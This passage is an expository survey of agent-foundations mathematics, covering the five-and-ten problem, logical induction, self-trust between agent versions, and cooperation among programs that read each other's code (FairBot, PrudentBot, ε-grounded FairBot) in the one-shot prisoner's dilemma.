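T's conclusion here is true. The agent doesn't take the ten, so a conditional that begins "if the agent takes the ten" is true whatever follows it. The mistake is to treat that conditional as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took the ten. Searching longer doesn't help, because the proof is correct and the agent would only find it again.

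The design looks slightly rigged, since finding a proof always leads to the five. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs about what each bill is worth, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first one it finds. In this simple universe, it takes the ten. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer if we replace the universe with a more complicated program that pays out the same amounts. The genuine proof does get longer, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

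A few lines of logic are enough to fix this problem. Suppose the agent first searches for a proof that it won't take the ten, and takes the ten at once if it finds one. This search must fail if T is consistent, because success would make the proved sentence false. T can easily prove that taking the ten pays $10, so a proof that it pays less could be extended in a few steps to a proof that the agent won't take the ten. If the first search covers slightly longer proofs than the second, the second search won't find a proof that the ten pays less, and the agent takes the ten.

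The agent's designer must accept a rule that makes the agent do whatever it proves it won't do, even if that would be disastrous. The rule never takes effect if the proof system is consistent. A probabilistic version does take effect, making the agent choose a different action whenever it is too sure of its next one. The agent therefore tries every action occasionally and learns what happens. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it can learn the wrong lesson this way. Suppose the agent wants a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The agent may learn that stealing is profitable, because it has stolen only in rare random experiments that the interviewer couldn't foresee. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

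An agent's uncertainty about its hardware does little to solve the problem. The agent might be sure that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It can then work out what to expect if it goes right, but it will expect the other consequences of the damage too, and it may go left for that reason alone.

Most programs have no trouble with this choice. We can write a function that returns the payoff for each bill, try both inputs and pick the larger result. This works because we have already marked where the agent's choice enters the universe, and Demski and Garrabrant say that marking this place is most of the work. If the universe also contained a copy of the agent, we would have to decide whether to change the copy's choice as well. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that Emmy's difficulty arises even when everything else about the situation is known, not because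 they expect intelligent machines to leave ten-dollar bills on the table.

### A truth predicate with a margin of error

Both problems come from reasoning in which a claim is either proved or not. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried using probabilities instead, in their draft *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result as a "loophole" in a theorem by Alfred Tarski. Tarski had shown that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false".

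In the new system, a function P assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. It satisfies a reflection principle: if a < P(φ) < b for some fractions a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". The system's information about its own probabilities is therefore accurate to any finite precision but never exact.

This gap is enough to avoid the paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1/2", a version of the earlier example of an agent's belief about its own belief. Any probability above or below 1/2 would lead to a contradiction, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. The system assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but only probability 1/2 to the claim that P(G) is below 1/2.

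Christiano and his co-authors proved that a suitable P exists using the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem, as the later work on reflective oracles did. Their result has a similar drawback, since the proof doesn't give a way to compute P. Demski and colleagues describe the system as computationally infeasible.

### Beliefs as market prices

Three years later, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) gave a computable answer in *Logical Induction*. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Traders place orders based on the prices, and the reasoner has to buy or sell at the prices it has posted.

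Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, she has spent $5, which is the most she can lose. Every share is worth a dollar from then on, so by day 1,000 she is $500 ahead, and her profit will keep growing. A trader exploits the market if her possible losses are limited but her possible gains are not. These gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems announced so far. A market is a logical inductor if no trader whose daily computing time grows only polynomially can exploit it.

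This condition has many consequences, because some trader can profit from any pattern that the prices miss. Take a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For each input n, a sentence states that the output will be one of the three. Running the program would prove the sentence, but that may take centuries. A logical inductor still learns to price the nth sentence close to $1 by day n. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7.

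Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market in four steps:

1. List every trader who keeps within the limit on computing time.
2. Give each trader a budget, scaling down any order that might lose more than the budget allows.
3. Combine all of them into one large trader, giving the kth trader with a budget of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b). If any trader on the list could exploit the market, so could this one.
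4. Each day, look at how the combined trader would respond to every possible set of prices, and choose prices at which it can make almost nothing.

The fourth step uses Brouwer's theorem. Suppose a trader orders 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p, so she buys below 60 cents and sells above it. Garrabrant and colleagues use a map that adds the order to the price and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Here it turns every p into p + (0.6 − p) = 0.6, so the fixed point is 60 cents, where she doesn't trade. If she instead orders two shares at every price, the map sends every price to $1, and she can't profit from buying at $1. In general, at a fixed point the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so she can't gain, whatever turns out to be true.

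The map has to be continuous, so a trader's orders must not jump when a price changes slightly. Otherwise there might be no fixed point, as with the drivers who all switch roads at once.

If a strategy traded on only one sentence, we could find the fixed point by drawing a graph. Real strategies cover many sentences, and the order for each may depend on the prices of all the others, so we need Brouwer's theorem, as we did for many interacting beliefs. The algorithm only has to get close to a fixed point. It can try finer and finer grids of fractions, and the theorem guarantees that the search will end. So a program can compute a logical inductor, but not a reflective oracle.

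### What a logical inductor believes about itself

Logical inductors handle paradoxical sentences in much the same way as the probabilistic truth predicate does. If each day's sentence is "this sentence's price today is below 80 cents", the prices converge to 80 cents, and they get so close that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

They also trust their own later beliefs. Roughly, given that a logical inductor will later assign φ a probability above 95%, its conditional probability for φ is already at least 95%, even if the probability it now assigns to φ is low. This is the probabilistic counterpart of □P → P, the step the reactor program could not take. The inductor also comes to trust the system T whose theorems it receives. For any computable function f, it becomes nearly certain by day n that T has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than f(n) symbols.

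The formal result replaces the sharp cut-off at 95% with a gradual one, which matters for paradoxes such as φ, the sentence "my probability for this sentence next year will be below 50%". If the inductor learns that next year's probability will be exactly 50%, it should conclude that φ is false. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 50%, it assigns φ a probability of roughly 50%. Its current probability for a paradox can therefore differ from the one it learns it will assign later, even though it adopts its later probabilities in ordinary cases.

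The algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation. A grid of prices to the nearest cent for 100 sentences has more than 10^200 points, and the number of sentences grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They also prove that no computable rule gives the time it takes for a theorem's price to get within a given distance of $1. If we had such a rule, we could find out whether any sentence has a proof by waiting that long and checking the price, but no program can settle that question for every sentence.

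A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions. To make it an agent, we would still have to say how it should evaluate an action it is almost sure it won't take.

### Testing hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from the choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

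- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must test the hypothesis again and again by following its recommendation, and the total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit.

Suppose the agent can either bet on a distant binary digit of π, winning 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0, or take a sure payment of x, which changes from round to round. Under standard Bayesian theory, the agent should calculate the digit, but it may not have time. The common-sense approach is to bet only when x is below 1/2.

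The two conditions lead the agent to the same answer. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. Following it always yields x, so the agent can't go on rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, and after 1,000 tests they will have paid about 10 more than promised. The agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis either, or one that promises 0.499. Its estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of 1/2 and x. Since it may not overestimate, it has to earn that much, which it can do only by betting when x is below 1/2 and taking the payment when x is above 1/2.

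The same reasoning deals with self-reference. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent offered a sure 1/2 or a box that contains 1 only if the agent's own program takes the sure 1/2. An agent that knew every logical fact would know what the box contained, and would then do the opposite of what it knew it would do. The inductive agent doesn't need to predict itself. A hypothesis that recommends the sure 1/2 and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is always right, so the agent learns to earn at least 1/2 on average. To do this, it must take the sure 1/2 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

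The agent handles a repeated five-and-ten problem just as easily. If the ten is worth 1 and the five is worth 0.5, the hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" is correct whenever the agent tests it, so the agent ends up taking the ten almost every time. This doesn't require provability logic, and a spurious proof that the ten is worthless can't mislead the agent for long, because it judges hypotheses by what happens when it follows them. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that an agent with limited computing power can meet both conditions, so this simpler model gives the right answer.

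Its limits are serious for the other problem, though. The agent is sure to learn only in the long run, and may do anything in the first million rounds. It is also myopic, since it maximizes the reward from its present decision and ignores the effects on later ones. An agent may face the decision to build a successor only once, and nearly all the consequences come later. The theory also doesn't define what the agent would have received from an option it didn't choose, so it can't settle what the ten would have been worth to an agent that faces the choice only once.

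### Trust between versions of an agent

Demski and colleagues return to the question of successors, this time for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. They note that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors.

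An agent can distrust its future self for reasons unrelated to logic. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But if the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse, because paying can then only lose it money. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay on heads. Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory because an updateless agent pays without being forced.

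Their first result is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that an agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally valuable counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, and no version of the agent is really trusting another.

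A more realistic agent chooses each response when it is needed, and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it makes the same choice twice, with its memory of the first choice erased, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes there is a 90% chance that it chose red the first time, red has an expected payoff of $4.50 and green only $1, so it chooses red.

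To rule out such cases, the main theorem has to assume that the agent's separate choices fit together. It also limits each self-modification to a single later choice. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Forcing a later version of the agent to do y is worth the same as not interfering when that version would do y anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present act and a later one.
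3. The agent expects its later version's own choice to be worth at least as much as that best combination.
4. So the agent has nothing to gain by forcing the choice.

This result respects the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't need to know what its later version will do. But the third step is an assumption, which Demski and colleagues admit is a strong one. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The error carries over to the conclusion without growing, so an agent that is off by at most 3 units will never see more than 3 units of benefit in modifying itself. The agent still needs to learn to shrink the error to zero across all the modifications it could make.

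These proofs use only inequalities between expected values. We need the harder mathematics again to explain where the agent gets its probabilities, because it has to estimate the results of its own later estimates. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction to produce these estimates, but an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet done much computation. They offer some conjectures about how to fix this and describe the theorems they hope for as "still woefully unrealistic".

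### Does the obstacle arise without proof?

We can see why Löb's argument fails for ordinary confidence by replacing □X with "I am at least 90% sure of X". The derivation relied on fact (b), that proofs of X → Y and X give a proof of Y. But someone who is 90% sure of X → Y and 90% sure of X may be only 80% sure of Y. The argument uses this fact more than once and loses some confidence each time, so it never reaches its conclusion. (A reasoner that gave some sentences a probability of exactly 1, and could always tell which ones, would be back in Löb's situation.)

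An agent that relies on evidence can approve a successor the way an employer hires someone smarter than herself. It can look at the successor's record, test the successor on problems whose answers are easy to check, and accept some risk.

The best defense of proof concerns long chains of successors. If an agent rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its aims, the aims have only about a 37% chance of surviving every rewrite. With testing alone, we would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of corruption per rewrite is no higher than one in a million. But a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions about the hardware and the world, which also rest on evidence. And Löb's theorem rules out the very proof that the reactor program needed.

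A designer could also let the agent rewrite everything except its proof checker. The agent would then accept any change that came with a proof of safety in T, without needing to prove that T is reliable. People would have to vouch for T, as mathematicians do when they rely on arithmetic without proving its consistency from weaker assumptions. This avoids the obstacle as long as nobody needs to replace the checker.

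The five-and-ten problem is harder to avoid, because part of it doesn't depend on proof. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent that isn't logically omniscient may still know its own action in advance and may have absurd expectations about the alternatives. If an agent never takes the ten because it believes, for any reason, that the ten is worthless, it will never see evidence that it was wrong.

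## Do programs that read each other need logic to cooperate?

Löb's theorem stops the reactor program from approving its successor, but it can also help two programs cooperate in a game where economists would expect both to defect. Two simpler methods lead to cooperation in the same game without any logic, so we can use the game to compare the advanced mathematics with its alternatives.

The players now play the prisoner's dilemma only once, with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0). Defecting earns one more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two players who choose their moves separately both defect and get 1 each.

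In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives both programs' source code and outputs a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, because the best reply to a program that ignores its opponent is to defect. But other equilibria are now possible, since a program's move can depend on the other's code.

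### Checking for a copy

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if they play only once. Each knows the other will reason exactly as she does, so she can expect them both to make the same choice, and both cooperating is better for them than both defecting. This argument is controversial among decision theorists, but programs that can read each other's code can check whether they are alike instead of assuming it. In the 1980s Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

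Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so the two copies are a program equilibrium. This requires only a comparison of two pieces of text.

Tennenholtz showed that the same trick supports many other outcomes. Players can reach any combination of average payoffs that they could produce by randomising independently, provided that each gets at least 1, the payoff the other could hold her down to. Suppose that when each program finds exactly the code it expects, one always cooperates and the other cooperates 75% of the time, and that both defect otherwise. The first player earns 1.5 on average and the second earns 2.25, and neither can gain by switching programs. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which bargain the players will reach.

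CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. If one player adds a comment to her code, or writes the same program in Python when the other used C++, both defect. The players could give their programs a list of acceptable opponents, but they would then have to work out for themselves which programs belong on it.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

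Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent is written. Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate when they play each other. This isn't obvious, because each seems to need the other to commit first. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

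1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, the first FairBot finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" also gives a proof of each half. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

The argument uses only what the two programs do when they find a proof, so the programs can be written in different languages. They can even use different formal systems, including some that contradict each other, as long as both can prove everything provable in some shared system strong enough for the argument.

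FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. This gives FairBot a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting, which Barasz and colleagues count as a fault. Their PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

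The second test needs a stronger formal system. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, we have to show that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

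Neither program could run as described, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end. We can still work out what they would do. Barasz and colleagues defined a class of "modal agents", whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how their opponents treat them and certain simpler programs. A finite calculation gives the result of any match between two modal agents, and two members of the group wrote software that does it. The group also showed that PrudentBot needs to use a third program, because a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

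### How long does the search have to be?

To make FairBot into a real program, we can limit its search to proofs of at most k symbols. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do when k is enormous, and all of them answered incorrectly at first. They thought each program would keep searching until it reached its limit and then defect. This is good evidence that people can be confidently wrong when they reason informally about such agents, a claim MIRI's defenders needed.

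The ordinary version of Löb's theorem isn't enough to show this, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k. Critch's version concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number, such as "two FairBots with budget k cooperate". Suppose a formal system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof has to include the number k, but writing one million takes only 20 binary digits, so for a large enough k the proof of cooperation can be much shorter than k.

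Critch's theorem establishes that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. The proof appeared in a logic journal in 2019. In *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the proof while checking a list of open problems for him. The model proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

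In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since made the subject more rigorous using Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They fixed one formal system, Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the moves, and an exact way of counting symbols. They then proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem for that system and proved that two bounded FairBots cooperate. Their code contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents wrote most of it, but this doesn't make the proofs less reliable, because Lean checks them however they were produced. People still have to judge whether the ten definitions on which the results depend are the right ones.

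About 96,000 of those lines prove that if a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. Earlier work had assumed that the length grows only in proportion to n. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

However, it doesn't help much in choosing a budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant proof has as many symbols as k has binary digits, and that proving its existence takes that number of symbols raised to the 16th power. For k equal to a million, this is 20^16, or about 10^21 symbols, which is far over the budget of a million. The budget becomes large enough only at around 10^32. The real threshold could be much lower, since the polynomial is only an upper limit. But even with a modest budget, a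 blind search takes a great deal of computation, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10^130 strings of length 100. Duclaux and colleagues say that such searches are impractical, which is why they prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

Levine has made the missing number an open problem, asking how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need, given a proof of k symbols that P is true if it is provable. He says that a polynomial limit with explicit constants, for one standard system, would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Before anyone can calculate the threshold for FairBot from Critch's theorem, they have to show that a specific system meets the growth condition in the corrected theorem, and then use the repaired argument for cooperation. Levine also suggests a more modest start: write a bounded proof search for a weak formal system,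 run it on two simple agents, and tabulate the smallest k at which they cooperate.

### A program and its mirror image

Researchers often call the bounded FairBot DupocBot, which stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Swapping cooperation and defection throughout its code gives CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when k is large, even though their default is to cooperate. The proof is the one for FairBot with the moves swapped. In both cases, proving that the programs will act a certain way makes them act that way, so Löb's theorem supplies the proof. A program's default move doesn't affect how it treats its own copy, because neither copy uses it.

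The result of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their system. Their argument is surprisingly simple:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
2. Exchanging the two moves throughout a proof of the first claim turns it into a proof of the second, with the same length. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
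3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only true statements.
4. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every budget and doesn't use Löb's theorem. It needs only the symmetry between the moves and the assumption that proved statements are true. (The symmetry takes some work to arrange, since the system has to refer to programs in a way that the exchange respects.)

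Other matches are harder to settle. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It checks for CupodBot by searching for a proof of up to k symbols that the other program's code is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a proof would also show that no contradiction can be proved in the system within roughly k symbols. Logicians know that showing no contradiction can be proved within n symbols takes at least some fixed positive power of n symbols, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. If they are not, DupocBot defects against a program that is cooperating with it.

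Duclaux and colleagues studied 12 programs, which make 78 pairings, counting each program against its own copy. They settled 69, and the other nine depend on this question about proof length. The answer also determines whether PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy when both its tests have the same limited budget. The original PrudentBot used a stronger formal system for its second test, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program with a limited search can only be given a larger budget instead.

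They also found a mistake in earlier work by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, which described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and said that this program cooperates with CooperateBot. In fact, it defects against every program once its budget is large enough. If it had a proof that it would defect, it could prove that "I cooperate" is false, and the whole conditional would follow whatever the opponent did. The program would find that proof and defect. So a proof that it defects would lead it to defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent that always took the five-dollar bill was also misled by a conditional that was true only because its "if" part was false.

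Duclaux and colleagues then asked which programs would prosper in a population where successful ones become more common. They drew 1,000 starting mixtures of eight programs at random. When they assumed that DupocBot can't find the doubtful proofs, every mixture ended in full cooperation, with DupocBot still present. When they assumed that it can, about 96% ended in full cooperation. But the eight didn't include CliqueBot or any program that relies on random simulation, so we can learn little from this result about whether cooperation depends on proof.

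### Running the other program

A more obvious way to find out what a program will do is to run it, but two programs that both do this will keep starting each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld published a remedy in 2019, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) states in three lines of code. With a small probability ε, his ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs its opponent against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

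Suppose ε is 0.1 and the program plays a copy of itself. The first run has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. If it doesn't, it starts a second run, which has the same chance, and so on. The chain averages ten runs and exceeds 50 in about one game in 200. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one it started, so the first run cooperates too. The two programs therefore always cooperate, without proving anything.

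If a player submits DefectBot instead, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it 10% of the time and copies its defection the other 90%. DefectBot earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average, less than the 2 that cooperating would have earned.

A cleverer opponent does no better. It receives the same code whether ε-grounded FairBot is simulating it or the game is real, so it can't cooperate only when it is being simulated. If it cooperates with probability p, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In this game a player earns 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates herself. The opponent therefore earns

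1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below one half, this is largest when p is 1, so the opponent should always cooperate. Two copies of ε-grounded FairBot are therefore a program equilibrium. (Oesterheld uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which ε can be as high as two thirds.)

The table shows what each program earns on average, assuming that FairBot and PrudentBot have unlimited time to search.

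| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

ε-grounded FairBot is almost as good as FairBot, and the only difference is the 0.1 it loses to DefectBot. We can reduce this loss by choosing a smaller ε, but the chain of runs gets longer. At ε = 0.01 the loss is 0.01 and the average chain has 100 runs.

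We can also approximate PrudentBot without proofs. Suppose ε-grounded FairBot, when it doesn't cooperate immediately, first runs its opponent against DefectBot three times. If the opponent cooperates all three times, it fails the test, and the program treats it as a CooperateBot and defects. Otherwise the program continues as before. With ε = 0.1, this program scores 2.9 on average against CooperateBot. A copy of it cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time, so it fails the test only once in a thousand, and two copies cooperate with each other about 99% of the time. Two copies aren't quite in equilibrium, since a player could do slightly better with a program that never fails the test, but the result is close to what PrudentBot achieves with two formal systems.

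### Three or more players

Simple simulation works much less well with more than two players. Suppose there are three, and each program cooperates immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs both of the others. Each run then starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the tenth level has an average of about 360 runs. The process has a one in nine chance of ever stopping.

A program could avoid this by picking one of the other players at random and running only that player's program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which that method fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If nobody defects or takes anything, all three earn 6. If player 2 defects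 and the others don't punish her, she earns 11. To deter her, player 1 has to take 3 from her and player 3 has to defect too, which leaves her with 5. But if player 1's program runs only player 2's program and the result is defection, it can't determine whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3, so it can't determine which of them to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, as if they were at earlier rounds of a repeated game, and chooses its move in response to the whole history. Every simulated run starts from a lower count, so the process stops if the sequence contains a number below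 ε, which happens with probability 1.

The method can still require a lot of computation. With three players and a count of five, the program makes 1,024 runs if it doesn't store results, and adding one to the count multiplies this by four. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared random numbers, their programs can reach any payoffs that the game allows and that give each player more than the others could hold her down to. Their programs can therefore do nearly everything that Tennenholtz's comparison of code can, without being sensitive to how a program is written.

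If each program has only its own random numbers, simulation can do less. A modified version of the method still works when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move, as in the three-player game above and in our prisoner's dilemma. But Cooper and colleagues show that in some other games, no program of this general type can reach every outcome that comparing code makes possible.

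### When the methods meet

A program might meet an opponent whose author chose a different method. Oesterheld shows that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot will find it and cooperate, and so ε-grounded FairBot will too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

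Another program based on proof cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". That statement is true by design when the opponent is ε-grounded FairBot, so it has a very short proof that doesn't rely on Löb's theorem. The program needs the theorem again when it plays against a copy of itself.

PrudentBot needs a small change, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a certain probability, which can be set anywhere up to 90% if ε is 0.1. With this change, all four programs cooperate with one another, and any pair of them is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot doesn't achieve mutual cooperation with any of them.

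This compatibility makes the choice of method less important. A programmer doesn't need to know any logic to write an ε-grounded FairBot that cooperates with a program that searches for proofs, although the FairBot may have to wait for the search to finish.

Proof still has advantages over simulation in some cases. Suppose the opponent calculates for a year and then cooperates whatever the answer is. Simulating it takes a year, but anyone who reads its last line can quickly prove that it will cooperate if it finishes. Proof also gives certainty about a single game, whereas simulation leaves a small risk of cooperating with a defector.

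The opposite case is probably more common in practice. A large neural network may produce its answer in seconds, but Cooper and colleagues observe that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about that answer. FairBot would find no proof and defect, even if the network was going to cooperate, whereas ε-grounded FairBot could run the network.

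## Does the topology of a space of agents matter?

So far we have worked out what a few particular programs do when they interact. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant asked whether a single space could contain agents of every reasonable kind, all able to observe and respond to one another. He posed this as a question in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies continuity.

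Each of Garrabrant's agents makes an observation and then takes one of two actions, possibly at random. A policy assigns to every possible observation a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent takes the first action. Garrabrant requires policies to be continuous, so that a small change in what an agent observes changes that probability only slightly. He also assumes that each agent observes one other agent and nothing else. If X is the space of agents, then X is also the space of observations, and a policy is a continuous function from X to the interval [0,1]. Mathematicians write [0,1]^X for the space of all these functions.

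Let f be the map that takes each agent to its policy, so that f(a)(b) is the probability that agent a takes the first action when it observes agent b. Garrabrant wants f to be continuous, so that similar agents have similar policies. He also wants it to be surjective, so that every continuous policy belongs to at least one agent. Otherwise the theory would leave out some opponents an agent might meet. He asks whether any topological space X (a set with enough structure to define which functions are continuous) has a continuous surjection from X to [0,1]^X.

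### Lawvere's theorem

At first sight the answer must be no, because a diagonal argument ought to produce a policy that no agent has. William Lawvere's theorem of 1969 covers arguments of this kind. Suppose that f maps a set A onto all the functions from A to B. Then every function h from B to B has a fixed point:

1. Define a function g by g(x) = h(f(x)(x)).
2. Since f reaches every function, there is some a with f(a) = g.
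3. Then f(a)(a) = g(a) = h(f(a)(a)), so h leaves f(a)(a) unchanged.

The mathematician Andrej Bauer (2019) calls this the diagonal argument "in crystallized form". We can picture f as a table with f(a)(b) in row a and column b. We get g by applying h to each entry on the diagonal. If the rows include every function, one of them is g, and the entry where that row crosses the diagonal must equal h of itself.

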